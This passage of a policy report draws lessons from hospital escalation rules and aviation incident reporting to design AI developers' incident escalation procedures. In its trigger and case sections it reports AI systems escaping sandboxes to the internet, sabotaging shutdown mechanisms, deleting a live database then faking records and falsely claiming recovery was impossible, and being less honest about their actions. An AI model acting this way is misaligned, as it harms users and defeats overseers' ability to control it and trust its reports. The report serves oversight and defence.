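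The trial's choice of outcome may also have hidden some benefit. It counted unplanned admissions to intensive care as failures, and these made up about four-fifths of the events. But a team that reaches a patient early will sometimes move her to intensive care, and that may be what she needs.

The rule may also have needed more time. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports better survival at a single hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff, whereas preparation in MERIT lasted four months. Staff there made 48.7 calls to the team per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. Evidence from one hospital is weak, but its call rate suggests that MERIT tested a rule staff had only partly adopted.

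### Afferent limb failure

Such a system has two halves. Doctors call the first, in which staff recognise the problem and call the team, the afferent limb, after the nerves that carry signals towards the brain. The second, the team's response, is the efferent limb. Afferent limb failure means that a patient met the criteria but staff called the team late or not at all, so the warning did not reach people able to act on it in time.

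Trinkle and Flabouris (2011), in *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes*, reviewed the 24 hours before each of 575 cardiac arrests, team calls and unplanned intensive care admissions. In 22.8% of these events, the records showed that the patient had already met the criteria for calling the team and nobody had called. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found a similar failure in 22.1% of 285 team calls at a Portuguese hospital. In *Medical emergency team call within 24 h of medical admission* (2024), the figure was 29% for medical patients who needed the team on their first day. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites a range of 10% to 50% from earlier studies.

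The results vary partly because the studies count different things. These three studies also include only patients for whom something eventually happened. They leave out patients who met the criteria, got no call and felt better by morning, and those cases are the strongest argument for letting nurses use their judgement.

*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* locates the failures at three stages: detecting the abnormal sign, recording it and acting on it. Recording often failed in MERIT's hospitals with teams, where only 19% of the relevant patients had a complete set of observations on record. Staff cannot apply an escalation rule to measurements that are missing from the record. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies and also found that missing measurements and staff training affected whether wards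 recognised a deteriorating patient. At the last stage, a junior nurse may hesitate to bypass a doctor and call a senior team, just as junior staff in other workplaces stay silent.

Staff sometimes deliberately make no call when a patient's score is high, for example because they have agreed with a dying patient that intensive care would not help. *Real-world implementation* points out that these cases make the link between missed escalations and deaths hard to interpret, because some of those patients would have died whatever the staff did. A recorded decision of this kind is not an escalation failure, although a chart audit may count it as one.

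### Why later reviews look better

Later evidence looks more favourable. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research for an international committee on resuscitation. Of 56 non-randomised studies, 39 found significantly fewer cardiac arrests after hospitals introduced a team. None of the three randomised trials, including MERIT, found a significant reduction. AHRQ's *Failure To Rescue*, a rapid review for the US government's healthcare quality agency, concludes that these systems may greatly reduce cardiac arrests and deaths in hospital, but rates the strength of the evidence as low. It considered only recent American studies and found no eligible randomised trial.

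Most of the favourable studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team. This design can mislead, for example because arrests may have been falling anyway. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly between the baseline and study periods across hospitals with and without teams combined. A researcher looking only at the 12 hospitals with teams could easily have credited the teams with the improvement.

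Hospitals may also introduce a team because they have just had a bad year. Suppose a hospital that averages 40 arrests a year has 50 by bad luck and sets up a team. It will probably have about 40 the next year, a fall of 20%, even if the team does nothing.

Finally, a team can change which deaths get counted. Allan and colleagues note that up to a third of calls involve patients near the end of life. If the team's visit leads to an order not to attempt resuscitation, the patient's death will no longer count as unexpected. That may be much better care, but the lower count of unexpected deaths doesn't mean the team saved a life.

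Another trial in the review shows how much the passage of time can matter. Wards introduced the team one after another in random order. The raw share of patients who received resuscitation fell from 4.86% without the team to 3.61% with it, a 27% reduction in the odds. After the researchers adjusted for the date and for similarities between patients on the same ward, the estimated difference in the odds was zero, with a range from 31% lower to 48% higher.

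Allan and colleagues also found that more intensive systems, such as those with more calls or senior doctors on the team, tended to do better. This is some evidence that the benefit is real, though hospitals with such systems may simply be better run overall. Medical emergency teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests, but how many is uncertain. The evidence that a written rule increases calls is much stronger.

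### Martha's Rule

The rules described so far depend on ward staff to escalate. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in an English hospital that was treating her for a pancreatic injury from a bicycle accident. Staff did not respond when her family raised concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

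Martha Mills's parents campaigned for what became Martha's Rule. Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also call a helpline for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. The caller doesn't need the agreement of a doctor who has already dismissed the concern.

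NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports 19,177 Martha's Rule calls from September 2024 to July 2026. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official data, reports that 5,660 of these calls concerned acute deterioration, with 749 leading to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment. Treatment therefore changed after 3,432 calls, or about 18% of the total.

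More detailed figures run to March 2026, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026):

| Caller | Calls | Calls that concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from families to identify a deteriorating patient, but families found more than twice as many of these patients overall. A helpline open only to staff would have had a larger share of correct calls but missed most of these cases. Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 were still useful because they raised another clinical problem, such as delayed medication or tests.

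The calls also led staff to patients whom early-warning scores had not picked out. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to require escalation, yet 1,248 of the 1,816 led to a transfer or another change in treatment. People use the helpline when the normal process has not worked, so the calls overrepresent the cases it misses, and the 81% does not measure how often the scores miss deteriorating patients in general.

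In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to require a review, but someone still called the helpline. This suggests that the ordinary process had stalled or that its response had not satisfied the caller.

The figures have no comparison group. Some patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without a call, and NHS England does not publish how many survived because of a call. In its report, it warns against using the data to compare escalation tools.

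Hospitals have also received few calls. Even in the record month, July 2026, about 221 sites received 1,678 calls, or fewer than two a week each on average. Low awareness may partly explain this. In a survey reported in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), only 32% of the public had heard of the scheme, and people with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that callers needed clearer information about what staff had done after the call. It also found barriers for people who are isolated or have cognitive impairments, who may already be the least able to make themselves heard.

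### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA.

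The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA also employed the air traffic controllers, so anyone filing a report might be criticising the regulator's own staff. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. NASA has expertise in aviation but no power to punish anyone, and the FAA pays most of the cost.

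Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA anything they think is unsafe. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read each report and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it, but NASA can't order that organisation to do anything.

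The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence in an enforcement case, except for accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will also waive the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
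- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The immunity is fairly narrow. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record, and a pilot who knowingly breaks a rule gets no waiver.

The system has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976. In recent years it has received around 100,000 a year, or about 400 every working day, so many people in aviation clearly trust it enough to admit mistakes. It is much harder to show how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but the system was not the only change. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground.

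The number of reports cannot measure danger either, because reporting is voluntary. A pilot who thinks a controller saw her break a rule has an extra reason to report it, so mistakes that others can see are probably overrepresented. From 2001 to 2004, NASA tried to get reliable rates by interviewing more than 20,000 randomly chosen airline pilots. At first it refused to release the data, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines, which shows that an independent recipient can also withhold a warning.

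The best evidence for the system is therefore the specific hazards it passed to people who could fix them. No one has compared aviation with and without it, as MERIT compared hospitals. The case for it still seems good, because it costs little compared with one crash and would have given United a way to pass its warning to TWA.

### What AI developers can borrow

Early-warning scores are a poor model for warnings about dangerous users. A pulse of 111 means the same thing in every hospital, and researchers can check a score against thousands of patients who deteriorated within a day of a reading. AI developers have no agreed measurements of a user's intent, and very few attacks to check them against. A ward nurse learns within hours whether a call was justified, but OpenAI's reviewers may never find out what became of a teenager they decided not to report.

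The rarity of attacks also makes a trial like MERIT impossible. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups and hope to detect a 30% reduction. If the comparison group has *n* events, the other should have 0.7*n*, and chance typically moves the difference between them by about √(1.7*n*). For a 90% probability of a statistically significant result, the expected difference of 0.3*n* has to be about 3.24 times that size, which gives

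*n* = 3.24² × 1.7 / 0.3² ≈ 200.

At the event rate in MERIT, about 34,000 admissions would include 200 events, although the trial needed far more because hospitals differed. If 1 chatbot user in 10 million is planning an attack, a group would need 2 billion users to include 200 planners, and many more to include 200 actual attacks.

Warnings about AI agents are closer to the hospital case, because logs record what an agent did. A developer could measure its own afferent limb failure as Trinkle and Flabouris did, by checking, for each confirmed incident, whether an earlier log entry had met the escalation criteria. For the Medicare breach, this check would have found an entry from 54 days earlier that met them.

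Two features of the hospital rules don't depend on good measurements. One is the "seriously worried" criterion, which lets a nurse call the team without citing a measurement. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had no equivalent. The other is Martha's Rule's review by a different team, which would have suited the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user. At AI companies, a larger share of calls would probably be false alarms than in hospitals, where reviewers can examine the patient and often settle the matter the same day.

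An independent body could receive reports about AI, as one does in aviation, but the immunity offered to people who report would need changing. The FAA can waive penalties because it licenses pilots individually. AI engineers hold no such licence, and they mostly fear losing their jobs, which a regulator cannot prevent by waiving a fine.

Confidentiality would also be harder to protect in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and perhaps ten people at one of them know about a particular fault. A description detailed enough to help another developer could let the reporter's manager guess who wrote it.

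## Designing an escalation procedure for an AI developer

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got onto the live internet during training, through a gap in its restrictions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

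OpenAI already had a written rule for such alerts, which it had described the month before in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An escape to the internet presumably counts as such a violation, so the run went on for about five times as long as the rule allowed.

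A fuller procedure would have eleven parts, each meant to address a failure that has already happened somewhere. No developer is known to have tried them all together. In hospitals, written rules clearly increased calls for help, but it is unclear whether they saved lives, so a developer should expect more escalations and treat any reduction in harm as unproven.

### Severity levels

A severity level tells staff who has to decide and how soon. Its description should be testable, meaning that two people who read the same log would usually choose the same level. "Credible and imminent" did badly on that test at OpenAI, where colleagues read the same conversations and disagreed. A more testable set might look like this:

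| Level | An AI agent | A user | Who decides, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries something outside its task, meets a block and stops | Writes about violence without naming a real person or place | Nobody; the signal goes into a log |
| 2 | Gets past a block inside the company's own systems | Says they want to hurt a real person or group | A trained reviewer, within 3 days |
| 3 | Gets past a block on somebody else's system | Names a real place as a target, or shows a weapon | The duty manager, within 24 hours |
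| 4 | Is still active outside its permitted environment, or keeps running after a stop order | Names a target and also has a weapon or gives a date | The duty manager, within 30 minutes for an agent and 2 hours for a user |

The developer can test the level descriptions by giving two reviewers the same 100 old cases. If they choose the same level in only 70, the wording needs more work. At half an hour a case, the test takes the two reviewers 100 hours in total. Even with good wording, some cases will end up at the wrong level, such as that of a novelist who sets a shooting in a real shopping centre, so reviewers should be able to move a case by one level if they write down why.

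Doubts about a product are often too vague to fit the table well, as when testers found GPT-4o slightly off. The developer could treat any such doubt as level 2 and require the launch manager to answer it in writing before release. This would delay the release by a few days at most, unless the launch manager found a real problem while answering.

### Triggers

Some events should go straight to the duty manager without anyone judging how serious they are:

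- a model reaches the internet or another network from a sealed environment
- an agent gets past a refusal or a login on a system the company doesn't own
- a model edits or disables its monitoring or its shutdown mechanism
- a copy of a model's weights leaves approved storage
- a stop order fails.

The list is short because every trigger takes away staff's freedom to ignore harmless cases.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers more candidates. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War, in which analysts decide in advance which behaviours would point to a threat, then watch for documented cases. The paper lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition,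 goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal the developer did not intend) and gradual drift in behaviour.

Only some of these behaviours would make good triggers. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the best, because software can detect unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to copy data out. Self-preservation works when it leaves evidence, such as a disabled shutdown script. Scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing obedient, would be a poor trigger because reviewers could argue for weeks over whether a log shows it.

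Triggers also need an exemption for tests designed to provoke the behaviour they detect. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. A trigger without this exemption would have paged the duty manager 79 times.

The paper also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, but these describe the state of AI in general and are hard to apply to one incident. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said that recovery was impossible. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to three indicators, and their description of level 4 includes concealment, measurable harm, and three indicators in a single case.

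### An owner, a deadline and a default

Every signal at level 2 or above should have one named owner, who keeps it until another named person accepts it. This addresses the problem with Robbie Miller's email at Uber, which went to seven people rather than to a single owner. The owner also needs the power to act, including by stopping a training run at night. Keeping someone awake and on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. Having staff on call at home costs much less, but they respond more slowly.

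The owner has to record a decision before the deadline. The record can be five lines long: what the owner knew, what they decided, why, who else they consulted and what new fact would make them reopen the case. The owner can decide to do nothing if they give a reason. At 20 minutes each, 500 records a month would take 167 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a month. This requirement is meant for warnings that are left without a decision, like the unfavourable legal advice on Robodebt that nobody finalised.

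The procedure must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the warning is about an AI system, the default should be to pause the system, since staff can restart a paused run but cannot undo a break-in. If the warning is about a user, the case should go to the next person up. The default can't be a call to the police, because a visit may do real harm.

Pausing by default is expensive if many alerts are false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, even though cheap detectors do the first check and pass only suspicious activity to more powerful AI investigators.

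### When reviewers disagree

When reviewers disagree about whether to escalate a case, it should go automatically to a second team, which reads the evidence before it sees the first team's conclusion. Because this is automatic, a junior employee doesn't have to challenge a manager to get a second review. If reviewers read 10,000 cases a year and disagree on 5% of them, and each second review takes two hours, the second reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, or a little over half of one employee's time.

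The second team must be free to say that the threshold itself is wrong. In June 2025, a second team held to the same test of "imminent" danger might well have reached the same answer as the first.

Managers sometimes block warnings, so staff also need a route to the board or an outside body. OpenAI has a partial version. Employees who think the company should publish a case of misalignment can go to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). That does not help if senior leadership made the decision. With a wider route, directors will receive some weak complaints and an outside body will see confidential material. A company could limit both problems by requiring staff to wait until the internal deadline has passed, except in emergencies.

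### Telling people outside

When an incident affects someone outside the company, the company should send a preliminary notice within 72 hours of recording the incident. The notice should give the known facts, the open questions and the date of the next message. A full account should follow when the investigation ends. The drawback is that some preliminary notices will turn out to be wrong. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI's framework allows but does not require an initial public notice before an investigation is complete, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

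The notice must go to a known contact, who must acknowledge it. If nobody acknowledges it within four hours, the sender phones the next person on the list. OpenAI's email about Medicare waited more than 35 hours in an inbox. Under this rule, OpenAI's staff would have noticed the same day that nobody had acknowledged it. Contact lists go out of date, so somebody has to test them. Calling two contacts in each of 50 countries twice a year, at half an hour a call, takes 100 hours a year.

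The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, have reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI is working on a way to report incidents to the US government, which would be useful but would not have alerted the Australian government any sooner.

### Logs, drills and audits

Level 1 signals are too minor to investigate individually, but several together may matter. The log should group them by user, model, cause and outside organisation affected. Three in one group within 90 days could count as level 2. The drawback is that the company keeps records about people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will reach level 2 just by making dark jokes. Deleting level 1 entries after a year if they have not been linked to others would limit the intrusion.

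Drills show whether the procedure works when staff are tired or away. A good drill starts at an awkward hour and continues until someone at an outside agency answers the phone. The developer can also plant realistic test signals in the ordinary queue. If it plants 50 in a quarter and 40 reach an owner on time, about 80% of such warnings get through, give or take 11 percentage points. The developer can also see where the other ten stopped. It should keep the number of planted signals small, because real ones wait while staff handle them.

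Finally, auditors should review a sample of signals that staff did not escalate, as researchers have done with hospital records. A random sample can reveal common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. In the earlier example of an imaginary chatbot, reviewers dismissed about 119,000 flags, of which 22 came from people planning an attack. A random sample of 1,000 dismissed flags would have a 17% chance of including any of the 22. Auditors should therefore look hardest at cases that fell just below the threshold or divided the reviewers. Whenever the company loosens its criteria, it should also reopen every disputed case it decided under the old ones.

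### What developers have published

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies about their emergency plans as part of an index of their safety practices. OpenAI said it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, and could quickly withdraw a model everywhere, as it had done with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answer, reporting a written plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, at least one full drill in the past year and 24-hour contacts at government agencies. The index found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

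OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether each one is an incident, how severe it is and whom to tell. The published description contains no severity levels, internal deadlines or named owners. It provides for a review afterwards "if needed", but not for checking the warnings that staff dismissed.

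OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers the path from training to release. It requires a safety review before a model moves from sealed research environments to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, "may" review these decisions, but the wording does not require it to.

That autumn OpenAI also dropped a release after an internal warning. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that researchers had raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to proceed without asking the user's permission. The decision is encouraging, but it was easier than the one on GPT-4o in April 2025, because the concerns showed up in test results and GPT-6 Astra had come out less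 than a month earlier, so users lost little by waiting.

OpenAI now has a system called Control Room for stopping a model that is already running. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job gets no more output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this takes at most 35 seconds, and output also stops if Control Room itself fails. This fixes the mechanical half of the September problem, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order, so staff can still lose two hours deciding.

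| Arrangement | Status, according to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident response plan | In use | A general description |
| OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule | In use since August 2026 | One case, in which the run continued for about 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI's Control Room | In use for research | Its design, but not its record |
| OpenAI's review before each stage | In use | Whether a model comes out |
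| Z.ai's emergency plan and drill | In use by 2025 | The company's survey answer |

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room and no count of jobs stopped or of false alerts that led to a stop. Publishing those counts every quarter would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders judge whether the alarms are any good.

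### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check some of what the public can't. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. In November the company signed narrower agreements with four organisations, whose terms appear in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

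- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that only staff use.
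- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety procedures. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed have made similar criticisms. OpenAI has some reason to start small, since outsiders with an employee's access could leak valuable secrets and nobody has agreed standards for such work yet.

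The terms also make these evaluators a poor option for employees whose managers ignore a warning. If an employee tells Apollo about the warning, Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would put some pressure on the company. METR's work is more promising as an audit, because METR will see the monitoring records for the run and can compare what the monitors flagged with what the model did.

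### The Medicare breach under this procedure

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. With a 72-hour deadline for notification, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, about 26 days before it did. If the agency had still taken nine days to pass the news on, it would have reached the prime minister's office 66 days after the breach instead of 92. A contact who acknowledged the notice and passed it on the same day could have cut that to about 58 days. Neither change would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything.

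Only a trigger that software checks during the run could have shortened those 54 days. OpenAI has tested its newer monitoring system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face break-in. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. But OpenAI's engineers already knew what that incident looked like. The Medicare agent would also have been harder to spot, because it had permission to visit the site and went wrong only once there.

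### The Tumbler Ridge case under this procedure

If the reports that the user discussed attacking a real mall are right, the case would probably have started at level 3. The employees' disagreement would then have sent it to a second team automatically. Nobody can know what that team would have decided, but if it had an even chance of calling the police, and a call had a 10–20% chance of preventing the attack, the second review would have lowered the probability of the attack by 5 to 10 percentage points. That is a modest gain in any one case, but the review takes only a few hours.

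Reopening disputed cases might have helped more. OpenAI says it loosened its criteria several months before its letter of February 2026, so reviewing the case then could have led it to give the user's name to the police before the attack. The same rules would also have led to calls about other teenagers who were never going to hurt anyone, perhaps including the Texas student.

### Objections

Staff can follow a procedure like this without thinking, copying the same reason into every record and meeting every deadline while ignoring the danger. Planted signals are the best protection because they test whether warnings get through, regardless of how well the forms are filled in. They work less well for unfamiliar dangers, because the test's designer has to think of the danger first.

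More triggers and second reviews will also produce more false alarms, and tired staff may start to dismiss them all. But most of the extra work stays inside the company, where a false alarm takes up staff time and does not send police to anyone's home. The company should also retire triggers whose false alarms do more harm than their justified alarms prevent. If a trigger has fired 200 times without finding a real problem, the true share of real problems is probably below 1.5%. At 1.5%, there are about 66 false alarms for every justified one, so the trigger is worth keeping only if a justified alarm averts at least 66 times the harm that a false one does. A trigger for stolen model weights would easily pass that test, but one for minor rule-breaking might not.

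Company lawyers may object most strongly to the written records. A note that the company considered calling the police and decided not to would look terrible to a jury, and some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are already demanding all of OpenAI's documents on its decision. But even without a formal record there would be evidence, because employees send messages and talk to journalists. A dated record of the company's reasons can also show that it took care. The record could still hurt the company if a reasonable decision turned out badly. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting the use of these records in lawsuits, although victims would then find it harder to prove negligence.

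Publishing the exact description of each level could teach dangerous users what to leave out to avoid escalation. A company can avoid most of this risk by sharing those descriptions only with staff, auditors and regulators, while still publishing the deadlines, the second-review rule and the number of cases at each level.

A company's leaders can overrule any part of this procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Somebody has to make the final decision, and safety staff can be wrong. The procedure can require whoever overrules them to sign a written explanation and send it to the board and an outside evaluator within a few days. An executive willing to sign can still go ahead, and preventing that would take a regulator with the power to stop a release or a training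 run.
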